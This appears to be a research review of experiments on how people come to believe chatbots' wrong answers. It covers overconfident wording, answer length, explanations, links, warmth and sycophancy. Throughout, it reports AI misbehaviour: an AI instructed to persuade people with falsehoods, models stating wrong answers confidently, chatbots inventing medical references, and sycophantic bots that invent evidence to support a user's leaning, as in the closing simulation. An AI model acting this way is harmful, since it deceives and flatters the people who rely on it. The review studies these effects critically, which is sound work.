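The first experiment is harder to explain as sensible reliance. All its participants learned the correct answers, and they had little confidence about the fifth question. Those who had seen the AI get all four earlier questions wrong still switched to its answer 61% of the time, compared with about 40% if they had been guessing. When there are only two options, advice from a source that is always wrong is a good reason to choose the other one. These participants rated the AI's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but many took its advice anyway. The group had only 37 people, so the 61% is a rough figure.

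Jones and colleagues found that people's trust in an advisor started high and fell when they learned of its errors. The researchers had expected people to start out cautious and come to trust an advisor that proved helpful. In their fourth experiment, participants talked to either another person or GPT-5, without being told which. When the advisor disagreed with them in the first conversation, before it had a track record, people adopted the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time. Nearly everyone who talked to the AI guessed that it was one, so their expectations may have come from using chatbots elsewhere. They may also have found the AI's arguments better, since its messages were about four times as long as the human's.

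This work has two relevant limits. Participants earned nothing for being right, so they had little reason to resist a plausible argument. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade, even with false statements, whereas a chatbot that makes an unintentional mistake might argue less skilfully or concede when challenged.

### What the experiments separate

The third experiment by Jones and colleagues also shows how much an answer can do by its mere presence. Half of the participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line message stating which answer was correct. It moved 17% of them off the answer they had been most confidently right about, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Guessing alone would have moved about 3%. A bare answer therefore has some pull of its own, but most of the persuasion in these experiments came from the arguments that accompanied it. (How much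 the tone of an answer adds is a separate question.)

People may accept a bare answer partly because of anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer they see and adjust too little. Testing this would require varying whether people see the AI's answer before or after forming their own, which none of these three papers did. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, all the participants committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and many still changed their minds. So people can be misled even when they don't see the AI's answer first, though seeing it first might mislead them more.

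Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people set a lower threshold for answering when they have a fluent reply in front of them. The participants' confidence ratings fit a different account somewhat better. Participants were fairly sure of the answers they submitted, whereas a lower threshold alone would have led them to submit answers they doubted. This suggests that their threshold stayed roughly the same and the AI's reply made them confident enough to meet it. But participants rated their confidence only after answering, so some may have convinced themselves by then that they were right. It is also possible that the reply both lowered their threshold and raised their confidence.

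In the film studies, people may not have looked further because checking meant finding the right scene. Effort is a weaker explanation for the reflection problems, which take seconds to check once someone thinks of doing so. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected twice as many wrong answers when the experiment offered them money and feedback. They may have tried harder, or they may have learned from the feedback that the chatbot was unreliable. The experiment introduced money and feedback together, so its results don't show how much each explanation contributed.

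The other two papers offer a rough comparison. Marcoccia and colleagues offered money but no feedback, and accuracy with the AI rose by only 5 to 7 points. Jones and colleagues gave feedback but no money, and the share of people who abandoned a right answer because of a consistently wrong AI fell from 48% to 21%. The tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, and the payments were tiny. Still, the results suggest that laziness held people back less than not knowing the AI was wrong. If so, showing users where a chatbot fails should help more than urging them to try harder.

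People might also mistake the AI's knowledge for their own. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things unaided. Confidence also rose in their study and in Shaw and Nave's, which is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because a person who reports 76% confidence in an answer may be thinking "I know this" or "the chatbot knows this". Asking people to predict how they would do on the next six questions without the chatbot would distinguish the two, but neither study included this.

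### Rarer errors

The AIs in these experiments were all wrong more often than a good current chatbot is on everyday questions. The film AI was wrong about 89% of the time, and Shaw and Nave's chatbot about half the time. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

People may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. In experiments, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labeling images missed a larger share of the targets when targets were scarce. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the images contained one. Noticing a mistake in a chatbot's reply is a different task, but it also involves watching for something that is seldom there. Axios' *AI is still getting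 things wrong, more confidently than ever* suggests that people might stop checking altogether if AI is right often enough, and notes that checking can use up the time the tool saved.

People who catch a smaller share of a chatbot's errors can still end up with fewer false beliefs if the chatbot makes far fewer errors. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 questions out of 100 wrong and its users catch half of the errors. On average, they end up with 5 false beliefs. If a better model gets 2 wrong and users catch only a tenth of the errors, they end up with 1.8. But a smaller improvement in the model could leave them worse off. If it got 6 wrong and users caught a tenth of the errors, they would end up with 5.4 false beliefs.

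The total also depends on how many questions people ask. Someone who asks the better model three times as many questions, 300 instead of 100, would again acquire 5.4 false beliefs. That person may also have started to ask about medicines and contracts, where one false belief can do more damage than five about films.

Deferring to a chatbot also becomes more reasonable as it improves, which makes the remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose a user gets 80% of two-choice questions right alone, and the user's mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's. If the chatbot is right half the time, the user is right in 80% of their disagreements and should usually hold firm. If the chatbot is right 98% of the time, it is right and the user wrong on 19.6% of questions (0.98 × 0.20), and the user is right and the chatbot wrong on 1.6% (0.02 × 0.80). The chatbot is then right in about 92% of their disagreements.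 A sensible user who knew only this would defer every time, and would give up a right answer on 1.6 questions in every 100. To keep those answers without losing the 19.6 that the chatbot corrects, the user needs evidence about the particular question, such as a source to check.

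## How does a confident tone lead people to believe wrong answers?

When users wonder whether to believe an answer, the one clue that takes no effort to use is how sure the chatbot sounds. This clue is often useful between people. For example, a colleague who says "I think it's the 14th" rather than "it's definitely the 14th" is inviting you to check. Linguists call phrases that signal certainty ("definitely", "I'm sure") or doubt ("I think", "maybe") epistemic markers, and those that signal doubt are also known as hedges. The clue misleads people when a chatbot words its wrong answers as firmly as its right ones.

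### How often a confident answer is wrong

The overconfidence rate, p(wrong | strong), is the probability that an answer is wrong, given that its wording expresses strong certainty. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions as follows.

| Invented example | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong certainty ("It's definitely…") | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| No marker, or moderate certainty | 40 | 10 | 50 |
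| Hedge ("It might be…") | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The overconfidence rate is 6 ÷ 40, or 15%. This rate doesn't measure how many wrong answers are hedged. Here only 4 of the 20 wrong answers are hedged, so someone who believes every unhedged answer will accept the other 16.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When they asked only the question, about 5% of the answers expressed any certainty or doubt. When they also asked the models to give their reasoning or say how certain they were, 20% of the answers expressed strong confidence and 14% were hedged. Of the confident answers, 47% were wrong, compared with 68% of the hedged answers and an expected 75% for random guesses. The wording therefore gave some indication of whether an answer was right, but far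 too little to act on.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested three models on 7,494 questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The prompts included ten sample answers, half worded confidently and half worded with doubt, to get the models to express how sure they were. On average, 15% of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The rates for two versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, were 39% and 49%.

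The gap between languages may have little to do with tone. GPT-4o got 81% of the questions right in English and 76% to 78% in the other languages, and a model that makes more errors will usually state more of them confidently. It also left out the requested marker in most of its English answers but in few of its French ones, so the English and French rates are based on different selections of questions.

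These figures describe models that developers have since replaced. The overconfidence rate, which is the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong, also falls almost automatically as models improve. If a chatbot gets 3 questions in 100 wrong and words 80 of its answers strongly, its overconfidence rate can't exceed 3 ÷ 80, or 3.75%. But all three errors could be among the strongly worded answers, and then users would get no warning from its tone. For an accurate chatbot, the share of errors that are hedged is therefore a more useful measure.

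Measurements on newer models are scarce. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested 23 versions of open models in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, the probability that a model assigned to its chosen option tracked its accuracy best. The hedges and assurances in its wording tracked accuracy less well, and the percentages it stated outright (such as "73%") did worst. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained a usable signal of doubt, but much of it was lost in the wording. Some answers sounded more certain than they should have, and others sounded less certain.

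Larger models did better in this test. The largest had 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and leading chatbots probably have many more, so they may do better still. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a paper on how LLMs describe risks, cites a 2025 finding that models tend to use decisive wording and a 2023 finding that they reported 94% confidence on average, however good or bad their explanations were. Neither paper gives an overconfidence rate for the leading chatbots of late 2026.

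### A plain statement also sounds certain

Zhou and colleagues invented a trivia game to test how people react to an AI's expressions of confidence. Players saw a question, such as what the capital of Palau is, and only the first words of a reply from an AI called Marvin, such as "I'm certain it's…". They then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. Because the questions were hard and the answer was hidden, players had little besides the wording to base their choice on.

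The 25 players in the first version relied on 89% of the replies with a strong marker and 10% of those with a hedge. They also relied on 86% of plain statements with no marker, such as "The answer is…". Rathi and colleagues used the same kind of game and report that people relied on plain statements even more than on strong ones. The order differs between the two studies, but a three-point gap among 25 people is weak evidence of a real difference. In both studies, people treated an answer with no marker much as they treated one that sounded certain.

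This may be the most important result about tone, because the models made plain statements about 95% of the time when nobody asked them for anything else. Removing every "definitely" from a chatbot's replies would therefore change very little. People probably hear a statement without hedges as confident because they expect speakers to mention their doubts.

The game measures how people interpret wording, which is not quite the same as what they come to believe. Players could choose to look something up "later" without ever having to do it. A person with a deadline might accept many of the hedged answers that these players turned down.

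### The same phrase in two languages

Rathi and colleagues also asked whether a marker means the same thing in every language. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and each person played 30 rounds in English and 30 in the other language. They left out Mandarin because the models hardly ever hedged in it. Having the same people play in both languages avoids the common error of mistaking a difference between two groups of speakers for a difference between two languages.

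GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, and 59% of its Japanese phrases marking certainty or doubt expressed doubt. This extra hedging may not protect Japanese users, since participants were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on one in English. Japanese speakers perhaps hedge so routinely that a hedge conveys less doubt. Participants also relied on replies expressing strong certainty more often in Japanese (79% of the time) than in English (66%).

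Multiplying the reliance rate by the overconfidence rate gives an estimate of how often a strongly worded answer will be both wrong and believed. For GPT-4o, this is 0.66 × 11.3%, or about 7.5%, in English and 0.79 × 14.9%, or about 11.7%, in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues conclude that Japanese users face about 1.6 times the risk that English users do. However, the calculation assumes that people believe wrong answers as readily as right ones, and it covers only strongly worded answers, which were a minority in Japanese, so it doesn't establish that Japanese users end up with more false beliefs per question.

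Terranova and colleagues asked up to ten native speakers of each of seven languages how sure an AI seemed to be, and Japanese speakers heard less certainty in strong phrases than speakers of the other six languages did. If both results hold, people can rely more on a phrase that sounds less certain to them, so reliance must depend on something besides how sure the speaker seems. To be confident of this, researchers would need to ask the same people both how sure the AI seems and whether they would rely on it.

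### Hedges on medical answers

An early experiment comes closest to everyday use. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them consult any source they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw full replies, including links, that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The AI was right on four questions and wrong on four.

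One of these three groups saw no hedges. In the other two, a random half of the replies opened with a hedge, which was first-person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The replies were otherwise the same.

| Participants' correct answers | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% | 74% |
| AI, no hedges | 89% | 33% | 64% |
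| AI, impersonal hedges on half | 89% | 40% | 68% |
| AI, first-person hedges on half | 90% | 48% | 73% |

(The percentages are estimates from separate statistical models, so the last column isn't an exact average of the other two.)

When the AI was wrong, its unhedged replies cut people's accuracy from 65% to 33%. First-person hedges reversed almost half of that drop without making people less accurate on the questions the AI got right. But much of the harm had nothing to do with tone. People evidently give an answer some weight even when the chatbot has just expressed doubt about it. When a wrong reply opened with a first-person hedge, they still got only 52% of the questions right, well below their accuracy without AI.

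Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones, because the effects of the impersonal ones were small enough to be due to chance. But when they compared the two hedged groups directly, they found no significant difference in accuracy or in agreement with the AI, which weakens that conclusion.

The more detailed figures suggest another explanation, that reading first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" on some replies made people warier of the whole system, even when it sounded sure. When a wrong reply carried a hedge, the two groups did about equally well (52% and 48% right). When a wrong reply had no hedge, the first-person group got 44% right, while the impersonal group got 33%, the same as people who never saw a hedge. Participants' comments fit this explanation. Asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group blamed the AI's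 own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed hard questions or conflicting sources. The first-person group was also the least willing to use the system again. This breakdown was not planned in advance, so the result is tentative and needs follow-up.

When the AI hedged in the first person, people's average confidence in its answers fell from 3.9 to 3.4 on a five-point scale, and the share of answers for which they reported doing their own web search rose from 23% to 34%. The experiment didn't vary confidence and searching separately, so it can't show which change raised accuracy.

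The AI in this study also hedged at random, as often on right answers as on wrong ones. A chatbot that hedged mainly when it was wrong might help people more. (Whether hedges are a good remedy in practice is a later question.)

### What people learn from a chatbot's tone

In daily use, people find out over time how far they can trust a chatbot's tone. Zhou and colleagues simulated this with longer games of 50 rounds. Players saw Marvin's full answer and learned after each round whether relying on it would have been right. Each version had 25 new players.

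When Marvin sounded sure only about right answers and hedged only on wrong ones, players made the best choice 97% of the time. In the overconfident version, Marvin confidently gave five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, and players relied on 73% of them. Marvin's tone was reliable for the last 30 rounds, but players still made the best choice only 86% of the time. In a third version, Marvin hedged on five right answers instead. Those players did worse at first but recovered to 98%. A few confident errors seem to make tone less useful to players for longer than a few needless hedges do.

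The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of players to exclude people who were clicking carelessly, but some of those players may have scored low because the confident errors misled them badly. Montgomery and colleagues warn about this kind of flaw. The reported harm may therefore be too small, and with 25 people in each version, removing a few can change the averages noticeably.

A follow-up study, *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), shows that people judge a phrase against the rest of what they hear from the same source. In the study, 50 people played with two agents. Both often used moderate phrases such as "I believe it's…", but the rest of the time one sounded certain and the other hedged. People relied less on the moderate phrases when the confident agent used them. "I believe" sounds more doubtful among firm answers than among hedges. Reliance was also about 10% higher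 on questions that involved calculation.

The effect of a phrase therefore varies, so a developer can't assume a hedge that worked in one experiment will work the same way in a chatbot with a different manner.

### Longer answers and unearned confidence

Tone also includes how much a chatbot writes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, ran the main study of answer length, with 301 participants and answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. They compared how sure people were of each answer with the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to the answer, which users never see.

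They looked at two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between users' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence in them. To measure it, the researchers worked out how far each kind of confidence strayed from the truth. They sorted answers into bands by confidence, took the distance between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and averaged these distances:

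calibration error = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose people are 90% confident in 60 answers, 60% of which are right, and 60% confident in 40 others, 50% of which are right. Their calibration error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.22. If the model's own confidence has a calibration error of 0.08, the gap between the two errors is 0.14.

The discrimination gap concerns telling right answers from wrong ones. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Good calibration does not ensure good discrimination. For example, someone who is 60% confident in every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which answers to doubt.

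In the first experiment, people read each model's ordinary explanation and estimated the chance that its answer was right. Their calibration error was much larger than the models', and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they were too confident in the answers. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Chance of rating a right answer above a wrong one | Model's own confidence | People reading its explanation |
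|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The calibration result partly reflects the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right. As with the film questions, confidence that suits everyday questions would look too high on this set. The discrimination result is harder to explain this way, because assuming that most answers are right doesn't help anyone pick out the wrong ones.

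In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write replies that were worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" and had a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Replies with no explanation were about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". The researchers spread the nine resulting styles evenly over the questions, so no style was used more on easier questions.

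People believed "sure" answers more than "somewhat sure" ones, and believed "not sure" answers least. They also believed an answer more when it came with a short explanation than with none, and more still when the explanation was long. But the extra text didn't help them spot errors. Their chance of rating a right answer above a wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The answer was the same at every length, so longer explanations raised people's confidence without making the answer more accurate.

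The results for length are firmer than those for wording, at least where there was an explanation. When the researchers told a model to sound unsure, it often added reasons for doubt, so the content changed along with the tone. The nine-word replies avoid this problem. For length, the step from no explanation to a short one adds a reason as well as words, so the step from short to long is the better test of length alone. (What explanations contribute through their content is a separate matter.)

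Steyvers and colleagues think that people were reading superficially and using length as a sign of quality. Participants who thought they could get more than half the questions on a topic right were not reliably better at judging the model's answers than those who expected to do worse. Most participants couldn't have caught the errors, so they had little besides tone and length to go on. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they had rejected were right 39% of the time.

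### Why chatbots sound sure

A common explanation traces confident wording to the way developers train chatbots. They first train a base model to predict the next piece of text. Human raters then compare pairs of replies and pick the better one, and developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict these choices. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its replies earn high scores from the reward model. This process is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The proposed chain is:

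text written by people → raters who dislike doubt → a reward model that penalises it → a chatbot that seldom hedges

Zhou and colleagues checked each stage of training in models from 2023 and earlier. Human-written text doesn't seem to be the main cause of the confident tone. Base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more hedges than expressions of certainty, as did a version of GPT-3 trained on sample replies. Only the versions trained on human feedback used more expressions of certainty than hedges.

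In the collections of ratings that Zhou and colleagues examined, raters preferred plain statements to both hedges and strong expressions of certainty. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of rejected texts and 4.5% of chosen ones, and strong expressions of certainty in 2.9% and 2.7%. This preference fits the finding that chatbots mostly make plain statements. But the raters may not have objected to the hedges themselves. Hedged answers are wrong more often, and raters who marked them down for being wrong or vague would have produced the same pattern.

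The evidence for the reward model is clearer because the researchers changed only the wording. They used an open reward model trained on these ratings to score different openings for answers to the same questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strong markers of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. A chatbot trained to raise such scores would learn to drop its hedges. However, this was only one reward model, and companies don't publish the ones they use to train their main products.

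The evidence for the last step is a comparison of models before and after training on human feedback. The change from hedging to certainty matches the explanation's prediction, but successive versions of a model can differ in other ways. Testing this properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the penalty on hedges. In the models Terranova and colleagues tested, later training made the internal probabilities a less accurate guide to whether answers were correct. It also made the stated confidence more accurate, probably because base models are bad at following a request to state their confidence.

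The tests used to measure models' ability may add to the problem. Many give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On a question with four options, a blind guess then earns 0.25 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so a developer who picks the model with the highest score will tend to pick one that guesses. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points, and "I don't know" would score better. How much this scoring has shaped actual chatbots is unproven, and it doesn't explain why a model would word its guess so firmly.

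Steyvers and colleagues conjecture that explanations also sound assertive because the model states its answer first. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on what came before. Once it has written "The answer is B", the most likely continuation is a case for B, whatever probability it gave to B beforehand. One test would be to have a model write its reasons before its answer. If the early commitment makes explanations assertive, reversing the order should make them less so, even in a model whose raters disliked hedging.

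## What do explanations, sources, warmth and agreement add?

The experiment on answer length couldn't fully separate the effect of an explanation's length from the effect of the reasons it gives. Reasons and links to sources give users something to check, so either could reduce overreliance as well as increase it. A friendly manner gives users nothing to check. Agreement would be useful evidence from an independent adviser, but not from a chatbot that tends to agree with whatever the user thinks.

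### Explanations that reveal an error, and explanations that only impress

Someone who can't tell whether a chatbot's answer is right may still notice that one of the reasons given for it is false. But a reader who doesn't examine the reasons may take the fact that they were given as a sign that the answer is right.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on the experiment on medical hedges, tested which effect is stronger. They gave 308 people eight hard questions, each with two possible answers and a reply from an AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers also varied whether the reply included an explanation and whether it included three links, so each person saw every combination of correctness, explanation and links once.

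| Share of people who gave Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| With an explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% |
| With both | 80% | 77% |

(People accepted more wrong answers than right ones in the first row because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.)

An explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 5. The 5-point rise alone could be chance, but the participants' ratings are consistent with it. They rated how well each reply justified its answer from 1 to 7, and explanations averaged 5.5 for both right and wrong answers. When Theta was wrong, an explanation also raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7. The share who said they would ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%, so fewer people would have had that chance to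 discover the mistake.

Some explanations did expose errors. Theta wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People accepted 70% of those answers, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent.

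Kim and colleagues didn't assign the contradictions at random, and three questions are too few to rule out other differences between them. The 70% is also close to the 73% of wrong answers that people accepted when the reply gave no explanation (averaging replies with and without links). A visible contradiction therefore did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of an explanation.

An explanation can help when readers can check it against something, such as simple arithmetic, another sentence in the reply or what they already know. But being able to check it isn't always enough. Shaw and Nave's chatbot explained its wrong answers to problems that take seconds to check, and people still followed most of those answers.

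### Sources that most people don't open

Links on their own cut agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with right ones from 67% to 73%. Appropriate reliance requires both changes, and explanations alone didn't produce both. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer because the linked pages contradicted it. When a reply had an explanation as well as links, agreement with wrong answers went back up to 77%.

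Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and only 45 opened one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. People chose whether to click, so part of that gap may be because more careful people were more likely to open links.

Whether sources, explanations or both help most depends on how often the chatbot is right. In this experiment, where half of the answers were wrong, people scored 53% with sources alone, 52% with both and 48% with explanations alone. If Theta had been right 80% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, they would have scored 65% with sources alone, 66% with explanations alone and 69% with both. Explanations can therefore raise a user's total score while making the chatbot's errors more convincing.

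The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, which chatbots don't always provide. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation which found that AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and unsupported statements, and a case study in which ChatGPT invented medical references. Users may discover a bad citation if they open the link, but otherwise it looks the same as a good one. Several participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) cites experimental work in which citations increased trust even when they gave the claim little support.

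Chatbots can also appeal to authority without citing a source. Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 exchanges from conversations up to October 2025. Among answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and got a relevant reply, 31.9% referred to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The gap is probably smaller than this, because the saved records don't preserve every link users saw. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 29% of their replies. The records don't show how often users checked an answer elsewhere without saying so.

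### A friendly manner

Warmth might make users feel that the chatbot is on their side, or make a mistake seem less likely. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested the effect of warmth on 199 people. Each answered six multiple-choice questions with four options. The chatbot's first answer was right on three questions and wrong on three. For example, on the question of which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, it answered a mosquito, when the correct answer was a tigress.

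Participants were randomly assigned to a neutral chatbot or a warm one. The warm one gave the same answers, rewritten with emojis, the greeting "Amazing question!" and a cheerful offer of more help. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

When the chatbot was wrong, warm wording roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it (log-odds coefficient 0.72, p = 0.030). A typical participant who would accept 50% of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about 67% of the warm one's.

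This evidence is weaker than it looks. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers because the effect on right answers narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), but the effect on right answers was almost as large, at 0.66. If warmth did anything, it probably made people more willing to agree in general, and an analysis of all the answers together found no significant effect on agreement (p = 0.077). The researchers also adjusted for people's confidence, their trust in chatbots and the pages they had opened. These were all measured after people had encountered the chatbot, which risks the bias that Montgomery and colleagues describe.

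Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy or on whether people checked other sources. Agreement with wrong answers can rise without accuracy falling, because each question had three wrong options and someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer might have picked another. The study was also too small to rule out a modest effect on accuracy. Participants rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.8 out of 7 and the warm one's at 5.7, so the experiment tested only a moderate difference in warmth.

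Differences between people better predicted who checked. For each of the six questions, 82 participants opened at least one ordinary web page, while 63 never opened any. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. They did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong.

Feeling familiar with the topic also helped people when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong. A little knowledge may make a plausible error sound right. But people rated their familiarity after reading the chatbot's answer, so a convincing answer may have made the topic feel familiar.

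Yazan and colleagues measured chatbot literacy by asking people how well they knew seven terms, such as "hallucination". When the chatbot was wrong, people who scored one standard deviation higher had about 50% higher odds of finding the right answer. Literacy had no clear effect when the chatbot was right, and it didn't predict who checked the chatbot's answers, so it may help people judge what they read. The study didn't randomise literacy, and people who know the terms may differ in other ways.

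### Agreement with the user's first leaning

Sycophancy is hard to isolate because a chatbot that flatters a user also gives information. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) separated the two in an experiment with 1,510 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund. Each participant made ten decisions. They first said which way they were leaning, and were then randomly assigned to no chat, a baseline chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The two chatbots had the same instructions, except that the more sycophantic one was told to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

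If agreement pushes people further towards what they already favoured, those who lean towards savings and those who lean towards stocks should end up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this gap in standard deviations to combine the results from all the tasks.

| | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
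| Change in the gap between people's choices, compared with no chat | −0.22 | −0.03 (could be chance) |
| Change in the gap between their confidence in each direction, compared with no chat | −0.07 | +0.12 |

The baseline chatbot took the user's side more often than not, yet it narrowed the gap in choices by about a fifth. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the gap to widen. The gap most likely narrowed because more than a third of the chatbot's arguments still went against the user's leaning, and because it also supplied useful facts. On tasks with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after using it.

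The more sycophantic chatbot didn't bring people's choices closer together, so its extra agreement cancelled most of the benefit of the information. But it didn't leave their choices further apart than if they had never used a chatbot.

People became less confident in their initial leaning with the baseline chatbot and more confident with the more sycophantic one. Once the analysis accounts for differences between people and tasks, the fall shrinks to −0.05 and could be due to chance, but the rise remains. People can evidently become more confident in a leaning without acting on it more strongly.

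These were short conversations about economic decisions, in which few people have much pride at stake. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied personal conflicts instead, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

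Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read a single reply. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants who got sycophantic replies felt more in the right than those who got non-sycophantic ones, by 2.0 points on a 7-point scale in the imagined conflicts and 1.0 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.5 and 0.5 points respectively.

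Neither experiment included a group without a chatbot, so neither can show what would have happened if people had worked it out alone. In the imagined conflicts, the non-sycophantic reply sided with the readers who had found the person at fault. The difference between the groups therefore combines any effect of being told "you were right" with any effect of being told "you were wrong". The real conflicts also had no independent verdict on who was right.

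The "dependence" in the title refers to what participants said after one session. They rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the baseline one. Both results make sense if people like agreement only up to a point. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot about as agreeable as commercial ones with a less agreeable one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot at roughly the commercial level with a more agreeable one.

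### How agreement could mislead an ideal reasoner

A few minutes of agreement may do little, but some people talk to a chatbot for weeks. Journalists and support groups have described users who became certain of outlandish ideas this way, such as having made a great mathematical discovery. Case reports can't show that the chatbot was the cause. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) therefore used a simulation, with no human participants, to test whether agreement could in principle produce such certainty even in someone who reasons perfectly.

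The simulated user starts with a 50% belief that vaccines are safe, which is true in the model, and a 50% belief that they are dangerous. In every round, the user voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two new pieces of evidence, such as headlines, each of which points to the truth with probability 0.6 and to the falsehood otherwise. When replying impartially, the chatbot reports one of the two at random. When replying sycophantically, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. The user assumes that every reply is impartial and updates by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence.

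Suppose the user voices a doubt about vaccines and the chatbot replies with a worrying headline. Such a headline would have a probability of 0.6 if vaccines were dangerous and 0.4 if they were safe, so the user's belief that they are dangerous becomes

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.60

After a second worrying headline, it becomes

(0.6 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.69

The arithmetic is correct each time, but the mistake is treating the headlines as impartial. The user is also more likely to voice the doubt again, which invites more support for it. If half of the chatbot's replies are sycophantic and the user's belief in the falsehood is q, the chance that the next reply supports the falsehood is 0.5 × q + 0.5 × 0.4. This exceeds one half once q passes 0.6, which takes only two unlucky replies if q starts at 0.5. After that, the user's belief tends to move further from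 the truth as the conversation continues.

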